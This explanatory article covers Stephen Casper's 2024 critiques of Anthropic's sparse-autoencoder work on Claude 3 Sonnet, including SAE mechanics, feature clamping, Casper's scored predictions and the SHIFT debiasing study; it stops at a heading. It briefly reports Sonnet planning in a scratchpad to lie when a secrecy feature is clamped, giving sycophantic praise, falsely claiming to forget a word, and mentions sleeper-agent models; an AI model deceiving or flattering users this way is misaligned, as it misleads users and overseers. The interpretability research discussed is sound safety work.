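# Stephen Casper's 2024 posts on sparse autoencoders and the practical use of mechanistic interpretability

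## Background: the engineer's standard, sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's May 2024 paper

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal parts and computations. AI safety researchers hope this will help them find dangerous flaws that ordinary testing misses. One of the main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to express the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few components, many of which people can recognize and name. In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic published the results of applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial language models.

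Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published two posts in 2024 on the practical worth of this work. The first appeared on 21 May, the same day as Anthropic's paper, and the second on 11 October. Both apply a standard Casper had set out the year before in the twelve-post Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS). Casper later co-wrote a survey of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025).

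### The engineer's standard

Casper began the series on the forum LessWrong in February 2023, under the username scasper. In *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, scasper (2023) first explained why people want interpretability. Any evaluation short of deployment is a proxy for how a system will really perform, and a model can pass its test set with a biased or deceptive solution. Tools for examining the model's internals could catch what the test set misses. Casper complained that the field had not delivered such tools. One dataset already listed 5,199 papers on interpretability, yet engineers working on real systems made little use of them, and Casper saw a risk that this would continue.

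Casper's remedy was to judge an interpretation by what somebody can do with it. His example was a neuron in an image classifier. If a picture of what excites the neuron looks like a dog, the researcher can hypothesize that the neuron detects dogs. The hypothesis becomes more plausible if the neuron also responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, though the neuron may be doing something more complicated that correlates with dogs. The claim becomes interesting to an engineer when removing the neuron stops the network from recognizing dogs, including dogs unlike those in its training data, but otherwise leaves it working as before. Casper counted three kinds of task as useful: predicting how a system will handle unfamiliar inputs, controlling the system through guided edits, and replacing it with something simpler that does the same job.

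To be useful in this sense, a new tool has to be competitive, meaning at least as good as suitable baselines (existing methods for the same task) in a fair comparison. Casper warned against judging methods more leniently because they are difficult or interesting. Casper and several co-authors had built a test of this kind, which measured how well nine interpretability methods helped people identify the triggers of 12 "trojans", hidden flaws that make an image classifier misbehave when a particular pattern appears. Even the better methods succeeded less than half the time on average. Casper thought mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly avoided such tests and instead picked their best examples, studied toy problems, and relied on large amounts of expert labor to produce explanations that nobody then used.

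Casper did not want exploratory research to stop. In a May 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Casper gave three reasons for shifting the field toward applications: powerful systems might arrive soon, most interpretability research within AI safety already aimed at basic understanding, and a practical task gives a far clearer signal of progress than exploration does.

In the comments under the first post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a research program may have no useful tools yet because its plan depends on a component that nobody has built. Casper found this plausible but asked for an example. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, answered that researchers could not properly study the inner workings of language models until they had dealt with a problem called superposition, and that Anthropic's team was concentrating on it for that reason.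 The team used sparse autoencoders to tackle that problem.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values for one token at one layer form an activation vector.

Single neurons in a model typically respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can hold many more concepts than the space has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. If both hypotheses hold, a researcher can hope to recover the directions by looking for a large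 dictionary of them in which only a few entries are needed to describe any one activation vector.

An SAE learns such a dictionary in three steps. It takes in an activation vector **x**, a list of D numbers. An encoder then computes one value for each of F features, where F is much larger than D:

fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of D learned weights for feature i, bᵢ is a learned number, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Most features come out at exactly zero, which is what makes the code sparse. Finally a decoder rebuilds the vector from the features that remain:

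**x̂** = **c** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

The vector **d**ᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i, and **c** is a learned offset. A feature, then, is one entry in the dictionary: a direction in the model's activations that often matches a concept people can name. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

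The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and λ is a fixed number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty also multiplies each fᵢ by ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty while keeping the reconstruction the same, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every **d**ᵢ to match.

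An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the penalty. Let D = 2, F = 3, **c** = 0 and λ = 0.1, and let the three directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The activation vector is **x** = (1.2, 1.6). Suppose the encoder gives the first two features negative inputs, which ReLU turns into zeros, and gives the third a value of 1.95. The reconstruction is 1.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.17, 1.56). The squared error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.195, and the loss is 0.1975. Features one and two could have rebuilt **x** perfectly, with values of 1.2 and 1.6, but the loss would have been 0.28, higher than with the single well-aligned feature. A value of exactly 2 for the third feature would also have been perfect, but the loss would have been 0.2, slightly higher than with 1.95. So the penalty pushes activations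 a little below their proper size, a defect known as shrinkage.

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. That the features make sense to people is something researchers have to check afterwards.

### Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months before the May 2024 paper, Anthropic's team had extracted interpretable features from a language model with a single layer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model of commercial size. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) answered this question in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by training three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and the residual stream partly because it made training take less compute.

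The three SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In each, fewer than 300 features on average were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. Some features were "dead", meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. These made up roughly 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features.

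To label a feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly, often with the help of explanations written by a Claude model. They then checked specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature fires. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, scored about 1,000 activations per feature from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (a clean match). For four features chosen for their simple meanings, strong activations matched the label very well and weak ones less so. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, fired faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers found it much harder to measure how reliably a feature fires whenever its concept appears. They offer only a basic check, in which the bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages.

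Hand-picked features are weak evidence about the millions of others, so the team also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features were significantly easier to interpret on average. This is decent evidence that an SAE gives a more readable description of the model than its neurons do, but an engineer can't learn from it how SAEs compare with other ways of finding meaningful directions.

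Some features were impressively abstract. One fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code but not on the same typo in English prose, and it also fired on division by zero. The features' coverage was less impressive. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

### Clamping and Golden Gate Claude

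The second check was a causal test of whether changing a feature changes what the model does. Templeton and colleagues split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. They set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, added the error back unchanged, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They did this at every token and called the procedure clamping. They explain in an appendix that interesting results usually required values outside the range the feature reaches on its own, typically up to ten times its maximum in either direction. At around a hundred times the maximum, the output tended to become nonsense.

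When Anthropic set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours. In its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the company wrote that a user who asked how to spend $10 would be told to spend it on the bridge toll. The blogger Simon Willison (2024), in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic stressed that it had produced the effect without further training or a hidden instruction to play a part, and called it "a precise, surgical change". Anthropic did not test whether those simpler methods would work as well.

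The code-error feature was more telling because it worked in both directions. Raising it to three times its maximum led Sonnet to invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times its maximum led Sonnet, when given code with a real bug, to give the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

The paper pays most attention to features that its authors call safety-relevant, meaning that they have a plausible connection to ways in which AI systems cause harm. There were features for power-seeking, for biological weapons and for "biding time", among many others. The main clamping results were these:

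| Feature | Setting, as a multiple of its maximum | Change in Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | A program with a buffer overflow that also fails to free its memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Extravagant praise for a user who claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | A plan, written in a scratchpad, to lie to the user |
| Awareness of gender bias | 5 | Female pronouns for a nurse, with a comment on the profession's history |
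| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Racist tirades alternating with self-condemnation |
| Scam emails | 10 | A scam email in place of a refusal |

One case study came closer to a practical use. When asked to forget a word, Sonnet normally says that it has, which is false because a model of its type cannot delete anything from the conversation. The researchers found that a feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and said that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. However, the case study used a single prompt, which the researchers chose because it reliably produced a false reply.

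The paper's appendix does include a comparison with a baseline. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which clamping had already worked and built a "steering vector" for each, by subtracting the model's average activity on one or two texts without the concept from its activity on one or two texts with it. Adding this vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases. In the other five, only the feature worked. The comparison favors the SAE, because every case was one of its known successes and because the steering vectors were built from very few examples. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, writing that with more examples other methods "may be as or more effective than using features". They left a rigorous comparison to later work.

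### The authors' own warnings

Much of the later argument about the paper concerns how heavily it had already been qualified. *Scaling Monosemanticity* says that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. The researchers were not surprised that such features exist, since Sonnet had learned from countless stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots, and a model can know about lies without telling any. When they asked Sonnet about itself, features for ghosts, entrapment and dangerous AI became active. They cautioned that this was no sign of malicious goals or consciousness, since the model might need the concept of harmful AI simply to explain that it is meant to be harmless. They thought it was more important to learn when these features activate, for example during attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

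They also named two ways the method could mislead. An SAE may divide a concept among its features in a messy way, so that a different dictionary would lead to a different interpretation. And a feature's effects on the output may not match the texts that activate it. The team had seen no evidence of either problem but did not rule them out. Two observations, which they called "very preliminary", gave them some hope that SAE analysis would hold up on unfamiliar inputs. Features learned from text alone also responded to images, and many features fired both on a concept in the abstract and on concrete instances of it.

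The technical limitations that Templeton and colleagues list run from the easily repaired to the fundamental:

- The SAEs learned from text that included no images and no conversations in the format for which Anthropic had tuned Sonnet.
- There is no agreed measure of success. The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, which are stand-ins for interpretability, and the authors had no principled way to tell whether they had struck the right balance.
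- Models may spread one feature over several layers. An SAE at the middle layer cannot properly capture a feature that later layers help to represent.
- The dictionaries are probably short by orders of magnitude. Finding all the features in all the layers with current methods would take more computing power than training Sonnet did.
- Shrinkage significantly harms the SAEs' performance, in the authors' judgment.
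- Features are only part of a mechanism. Explaining the computation also requires progress on attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, and on interference among the weights that connect features.
- Even a complete dictionary would contain too many features for people to inspect.
- The underlying theory of features and superposition has had little testing, and concepts may turn out to have more complicated shapes than single directions.

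## The ten predictions of May 2024 and Casper's verdict on the paper

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic's paper appeared, Casper published a list of ten things it might accomplish and gave each a probability. The full wording of the list is preserved in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted on the Manifold prediction market. Casper scored the predictions on 21 May in *EIS XIII* (2024), the thirteenth post of the sequence.

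| | Task | Probability | Outcome | Baseline Casper named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eye test: people look at the inputs that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Done | None |
| 2 | Streetlight edits: researchers pick features that look interpretable, then raise or lower them as the model runs | 95% | Done | None |
| 3 | A cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Done | None |
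| 4 | Fine-tuning a model through its SAE features | 20% | Not done | LoRA and similar methods |
| 5 | Passive scoping: removing abilities that the SAE's training data never called on | 20% | Not done | A dense autoencoder and model distillation |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behavior that was present in the SAE's training data | 25% | Not done | Screening the data |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new bug that was absent from the SAE's training data | 5% | Not done | None |
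| 8 | Detecting anomalies from the SAE's reconstruction error | 15% | Not done | A non-sparse autoencoder |
| 9 | Latent adversarial training on the SAE's features | 10% | Not done | None |
| 10 | Arbitrary edits, chosen without first looking at the features | 5% | Not done | Model editing and fine-tuning methods |

### Why only seven of the tasks could show usefulness

Casper expected tasks 1 to 3 because interpretability researchers had done all of them before. He thought none of them could show that SAEs are useful "in a way that is competitive with other techniques". An eye test shows whether a label seems right to the person looking. A streetlight edit shows that a feature affects the output, but the researcher chooses the edit after seeing which features the SAE has found, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the tool would fail on an edit that somebody needed. A proof of concept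 shows that an SAE can do a kind of job, but not whether an older method that takes fewer resources does it better.

The remaining tasks are jobs an engineer might want done, and for most of them Casper named the existing method that an SAE would have to beat.

Task 4 concerns parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which adapts a model by training a small number of added or selected parameters. The usual baseline is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. Casper suggested instead training a sparse set of weights and biases on the SAE's features, but he would not have been surprised if LoRA performed better.

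Passive scoping (task 5) exploits a weakness of SAEs, which learn to reconstruct only the kinds of activation found in their training data. A model forced to work from the reconstruction might therefore lose abilities that were not used in that data. Casper's example was a model that gives bomb-making instructions after a user bypasses its safeguards. If the data contained no such behavior, the ability might disappear without anyone having to identify it. Anthropic's clamping experiments could not have revealed this effect, because the researchers added the reconstruction error back in, which restored whatever the SAE had missed. Casper wanted a comparison with a dense autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty, and with distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the old one's outputs. Either method might remove the unwanted abilities just as well.

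Tasks 6 and 7 both involve finding a fault and repairing it by hand. In task 6, the SAE's training data contains the harmful behavior, so researchers could look for features that represent it and switch them off. But they could also search the data for the behavior directly, and Casper doubted that an SAE would compete with that. Task 7 is much harder because the SAE's training data contains no example of the fault. Casper's example was a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until some trigger makes it defect. He saw no reason to expect a repair under those conditions, but one would be evidence that SAEs give a generalizable understanding of the network.

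Task 8 involves treating a large reconstruction error as a warning that the model is in an unusual state, perhaps because someone is trying to get around its safeguards. Casper asked for a comparison with a non-sparse autoencoder because any autoencoder tends to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly. Task 9 adapts latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave well while its internal activations are perturbed to make it fail. In this task, the perturbations would apply to the SAE's feature values. Casper thought Anthropic was interested in the idea but not yet working on it.

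For task 10, Casper proposed taking a random sample of the edits from the paper on MEMIT, a method for changing many facts in a language model by altering its weights, and attempting the same edits with an SAE. Random sampling would keep researchers from choosing edits that are easy for SAEs. Casper doubted that this would work well, but then expressed confidence that SAEs "would be competitive" with other methods. This contradicts the stated doubt and is probably a slip for "wouldn't".

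Casper's tests are about usefulness, and an SAE could pass two of them without helping anyone understand the model. He said that success at task 4 would be "just PEFT" and that passive scoping "wouldn't be actual interp".

Casper's marking looks fair. The hardest distinction to judge is between tasks 3 and 6. Casper gave Anthropic credit for task 3 because its researchers had identified specific features relevant to safety, but not for task 6, which required them to find and remove a harmful behavior competitively with other methods. The case in which clamping a feature made Sonnet admit that it could not forget a word comes close to such a fix, but it used one hand-picked prompt and no comparison with another method.

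### What the score of −0.74 can support

Casper noted that everything above 50% had happened and everything below 50% had not, and accepted that the predictions were "accurate in one sense". Casper nevertheless concluded that the paper had "underperformed expectations", and supported this with a score. A task with probability p earned the paper 1 − p points if Anthropic did it and cost p points if Anthropic did not:

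- Done: 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26
- Not done: 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.00
- Score: 0.26 − 1.00 = −0.74

A simpler way to get the same score is to subtract the expected number of completed tasks from the actual number. This works because completing a task with probability p raises the score by one point, from −p to 1 − p, whatever the value of p. Three tasks were done, and the ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so the score is 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

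One commenter on *EIS XIII* defended the verdict by comparing it to the stock market, where a profitable company's shares fall if its profits are lower than investors expected. The comparison is sound, but it leaves open how large a shortfall has to be to matter. Casper did not calculate this. The figures in the next three paragraphs are not his, but follow from the ten probabilities if the tasks were independent.

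The variance of the number of tasks done is the sum of p(1 − p) over the ten tasks, or about 1.04, so the standard deviation is about 1.02. The paper fell short of expectations by roughly 0.7 of a standard deviation. Casper's probabilities imply about a 43% chance that Anthropic would do three tasks or fewer. One more success, at any of the seven harder tasks, would have raised the score to +0.26, and by the same reasoning the paper would have exceeded expectations.

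The exact pattern of results was also the most likely one. Its probability was about 25%, the product of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 for the tasks done and 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.95, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for the others. The figure most favorable to Casper's verdict is the roughly 67% chance that Anthropic would manage at least one of the seven harder tasks. Managing none of them left some room for disappointment, but it had a one-in-three chance and was hardly a surprise. These calculations assume that the tasks were independent, which they probably were not. A team that had decided to test its SAEs against baselines might well have done several of them at once. That would widen the spread of plausible scores and make −0.74 even less remarkable.

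Casper's ten predictions were very accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.022. This score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. If Casper's probabilities had been exactly right, the expected score would have been about 0.10, so Casper could have been somewhat more confident. Ten related predictions about one paper, graded by Casper, are a limited track record, but they suggest that Casper knew what this line of research was likely to produce.

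The score is therefore weak evidence that the paper was a disappointment. It also weights all tasks equally, so an eye test counts as much as repairing a sleeper agent would. Casper's case depends on which tasks Anthropic left undone.

### Cherry-picked examples and missing baselines

*EIS XIII* opens by praising the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights", and Casper called its illustrative examples useful for science. Casper also thought SAEs could provide clues about what goes on inside models, and cited work by Marks and colleagues (2024) as a sign that SAEs could help with practical tasks that had not been cherry-picked. But Casper objected that Anthropic had kept producing attractive demonstrations without testing whether its methods beat the alternatives. Casper traced the demand for practical tests back to 2016 and said that Anthropic's team knew of the criticism.

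One reader found this too harsh. The reader argued that nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large model, since the method might have needed further optimization, or larger models might have turned out easier because they pack fewer concepts into superposition. Outside researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but not this test on a large model. The reader was content for Anthropic to first settle whether SAEs scaled, and would side with Casper only if another year passed without significant progress on checking how robust the approach was.

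That is a good defense of the experiment Anthropic ran, but it does less to excuse the missing comparisons. Outsiders had no access to Sonnet's weights or the three SAEs, so only Anthropic could have tested those SAEs against other methods on that model. Training the SAEs was also the expensive part. Mowshowitz reports in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* Anthropic's argument that researchers need to learn the dictionary only once per model, after which further work is usually quick and cheap.

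Another commenter asked whether steering should count as a practical task. Developers normally shape a model's behavior by training it on people's ratings of its answers, and the commenter suggested that steering with features found without such supervision might avoid some of that training's problems. Casper replied that the steering experiments were good and were the reason the paper had passed task 3, but that they fell short of tasks 6 and 10 for two reasons. Anthropic had looked for edits that were easy to find, when ideally it would have started with a predetermined set. It had also not compared steering with a baseline, although researchers could already make specific changes to a model through fine-tuning, direct editing, other kinds of steering and careful selection of training data. Casper conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs so much computation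 before the first edit, but he still thought a baseline was necessary.

Casper's statement that there was no baseline is slightly too strong. The appendix to Anthropic's paper includes a small comparison with steering vectors, though on terms that favored clamping. Another commenter mentioned this "brief interlude" but still counted the lack of comparisons among the paper's main flaws. As an easy improvement, the commenter suggested measuring whether clamping the sycophancy feature changes a model's results on an existing sycophancy benchmark. This would have given a rate over many prompts instead of one striking reply, and researchers could have used the same test on rival methods.

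Anthropic also claimed that SAEs, unlike older tools, let researchers search for anything without choosing a concept beforehand. A linear probe, for instance, is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognize one chosen concept. Mowshowitz wrote that it is "a big deal that this allows you to be surprised". Benchmarks built around known behaviors would not measure this benefit. Task 7 would test it because its bug is new, but Casper gave that task only a 5% chance.

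### Overgeneral claims and interpretability illusions

Casper accused Anthropic of "Motte and Bailey claims", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. One example was the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". Anthropic had evidence for the narrower claim that, in the middle layer of one large model, features were on average easier to interpret than neurons. Casper also objected to the description of the features as highly abstract, multilingual and multimodal. Some of them were, but the paper's list of findings describes the features in general this way.

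Casper also said the paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, to which he thought Anthropic's methods were prone. He cited *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), which showed that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, can suggest one clear concept in one collection of text and a quite different concept in another. The same was true of directions in the space of activations, which is what SAE features are. Anthropic had taken some precautions. It examined weaker activations as well as the strongest for a few features, and it observed that many features also responded to images. But it did not systematically repeat its labeling on different collections of text, which is how Bolukbasi and colleagues exposed the illusion.

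Other readers found similar problems in the published features. The reading notes *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* approve of the result overall and praise the code-error feature in particular, but warn that naming a feature after its strongest examples creates "a false sense of security". According to the notes, when the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires, it is usually responding to something other than the bridge.

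A commenter on *EIS XIII* noticed the opposite fault in a feature for AI systems that endanger humanity. Ideally, the feature would activate more strongly on text more closely related to that danger. Yet some of its weakest activations came from highly relevant passages, including one about machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own. The commenter picked that example by hand, so it is weak evidence of how common the fault is.

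Both faults would matter to an engineer who wanted to use a feature as an alarm for malicious behavior. An alarm with a high threshold would miss relevant text that activates the feature only weakly, and Anthropic had already acknowledged that it could not easily measure such misses. The commenter thought a threshold near zero was the only reasonable choice for the AI-danger feature, but the alarm might then go off constantly if that feature also resembles the bridge feature.

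Casper argued that peer review normally catches overgeneral claims and missing citations, and that Anthropic did not take part in it. Public criticism served some of the same purpose. The LessWrong reader who announced that the site had chosen Casper's post for its curated list valued it partly as an immediate review, and another reader remarked that hype is useful because it attracts sharp criticism. But forum commenters, unlike journal reviewers, cannot require revisions to a paper.

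### Publicity, the claim to governments and safety washing

The most serious charges in *EIS XIII* concern how Anthropic presented the work to the public. Casper complained that each new result came with a wave of posts from the company and its employees, announcing a breakthrough and then adding that some work remained. Casper also thought that Anthropic had apparently arranged for a *New York Times* article to come out alongside the paper, but that the article covered the limitations helpfully. One commenter answered that eye-catching results build excitement for interpretability research. Another considered the work useful but wanted less excitement about research in this style, and thought it a bad sign if people consistently overrate a field meant to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Anthropic's researchers often speak of making a model safe by checking all its features for hidden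 deception, which the commenter thought would require much better technology and much more precise results.

Casper argued that the publicity had real-world consequences and gave a policy memo as an example. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had been telling governments that AI models were no longer "black boxes". Its open letter to President Biden dates from November 2023, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *Lies and deception*. Casado (2023), a partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*. He was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI, on the grounds that many people can inspect open code and find its flaws. Reading a model's code does not reveal how the model reaches its conclusions, but Casado wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

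That claim was false. The firm repeated it to the UK Parliament, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page co-written by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The page also quotes Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, as saying that the statement was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Casado later admitted that the statement was untrue, as did the programmer John Carmack, who had signed it without proofreading it.

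Commenters on Casper's post objected that Anthropic was not to blame. One noted that its researchers had been clear that interpretability was far from solved, both in the paper and in the *New York Times*, where Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke of many remaining challenges. Another said that Andreessen Horowitz had lied to governments, not been misled by Anthropic's hype. Casper called these points "basically fair" and agreed that Olah and the others did a good job of saying how much remained to be done. But he replied that when the public or officials come to believe that interpretability has been or will be solved, one has to ask where they got the idea, and that sweeping sentences like the one about "large models" contribute to this belief. A third commenter thought it somewhat reasonable to expect researchers to write defensively, so that hostile readers cannot misuse their words, but admitted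 that the effort might not be worth it.

The dates weaken Casper's example. The letter to Biden came about six months before the May 2024 paper, so the paper, including the sentence Casper quoted, cannot have prompted the claim. Anthropic's publicity for its one-layer result in October 2023 could have prompted it. But the firm that made the claim never specified which advances it meant, and the timing is the only evidence of a connection. Casper's broader point about careless wording does not depend on this case.

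Casper's most serious suspicion was safety washing, which means presenting work as safety research to improve a reputation when it does little for safety. Anthropic's employees said that concern for safety motivated their work, and the team knew that critics wanted practical tests, yet it kept publishing demonstrations. Casper was "starting to wonder" whether a wish to win approval on social media, in the news and from governments explained this better than concern for safety did. Nanda's earlier argument that useful tools had to wait for progress on superposition would be an innocent explanation for the same behavior. Anthropic's researchers also wrote that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety, which a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do. Casper offered no direct evidence about motives, and described the charge as a growing worry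 that later research from Anthropic could relieve.

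## Five tiers of rigor, eight new tests and a changed worry

In the October post, Casper was more hopeful about the tools than in May but less sure that better tools would make AI safer. Casper graded recent interpretability research on a scale of rigor, replaced the May forecast with a stricter one, and asked what would happen if the field succeeded.

### The five tiers

1. Pontification: researchers declare a model interpreted, either by definition or by looking at results and asserting a hypothesis about them. Casper accepted that hypotheses are part of science. To move up, the researchers have to test one.
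2. Basic science: researchers use their interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true. To move up, they have to do a type of task that somebody might need done.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: researchers do such a task, but in a toy setting, with hand-picked examples, or where they had already seen the tool work. To move up, they need a realistic task and a comparison with other methods.
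4. Useful engineering: the tool does a useful job that nothing else can do, or is competitive with the methods that can. To move up, it has to reduce risk more than it advances AI capabilities.
5. Net safety benefit: researchers show convincingly that the tool does so.

For tier 4, Casper first asked for a tool that is unique or competitive and then for proof that it is better than other techniques, so it is unclear whether a tool that only matches them qualifies. The first four tiers are based on what a study has shown, while tier 5 is based on a tool's net effect on safety. That effect depends on what people later do with the tool, which no benchmark can measure in advance.

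Casper thought nobody had reached tier 5 and that one study had barely reached tier 4. He put several recent results high in tier 3, including Golden Gate Claude and a clean method by Arditi and colleagues for controlling whether a model refuses requests. He wished Anthropic had tried machine unlearning (removing a capability or piece of knowledge from a trained model) instead of making Golden Gate Claude. He gave the most praise in tier 3 to a result that used SAEs to repair a biased classifier.

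### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier took as input the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It named the right profession only 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

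The usual remedy is to add disambiguating labels, which here would mean examples of male nurses and female professors. Marks and colleagues did without them. Their method, SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's answers. Let m be the classifier's error on a biography, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The effect of a feature with activation a is the change in m when the researchers set a to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they approximated the effect from the slope of m:

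effect ≈ −a × (average of ∂m/∂a at ten evenly spaced values between 0 and a)

This left 67 features with a large effect. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task. One of these fired on female-related words in women's biographies and made the model more likely to produce "husband" and "née". They kept the others, such as one that fired on nursing terms. They then set the 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

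Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, in the conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The table shows accuracies in percent on the balanced test set. In the gender columns, 50 means the classifier ignores gender. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
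|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neurons removed with the help of balanced labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Features removed with the help of balanced labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
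| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck is the fairest comparison, since it doesn't use disambiguating labels either. Its classifier uses only how closely a biography resembles each of 20 words that the researchers chose for the task, such as "hospital" and "tenure". SHIFT did better than the concept bottleneck on Pythia. On Gemma it did much worse until the researchers retrained the classifier, after which it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced labels. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the human choice of features mattered. The researchers could not run SHIFT with neurons, because they could interpret hardly any of the relevant ones.

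Casper expected to find flaws in the paper but was impressed. He called the task a toy because the model was small and the bias known, but he thought the method suited realistic debugging, in which people may not know in advance what they are looking for. The experiment only partly tests this, since Marks and colleagues built the gender bias into the data themselves and then judged the features. They also thank Casper, among others, for discussing ideas that led to the experiment, so he was not entirely an outside reader.

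A simpler method worked as well as SHIFT. *Sparse Feature Circuits* did not compare SHIFT with deleting gendered words from the biographies, but a later forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, did. It reports that removing pronouns and gendered titles, then training a classifier on an early layer of Pythia, gave 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% on the worst group. SHIFT with retraining had scored 93.1% and 89.0%. The post also reports that removing just ten features, all from the SAE on the model's input embeddings, gave 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55. Most of the benefit therefore came from features close to individual words. The post concludes that the dataset is too easy to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, but anyone reading the training biographies could have noticed that.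 The result supports Casper's decision to keep *Sparse Feature Circuits* in tier 3.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

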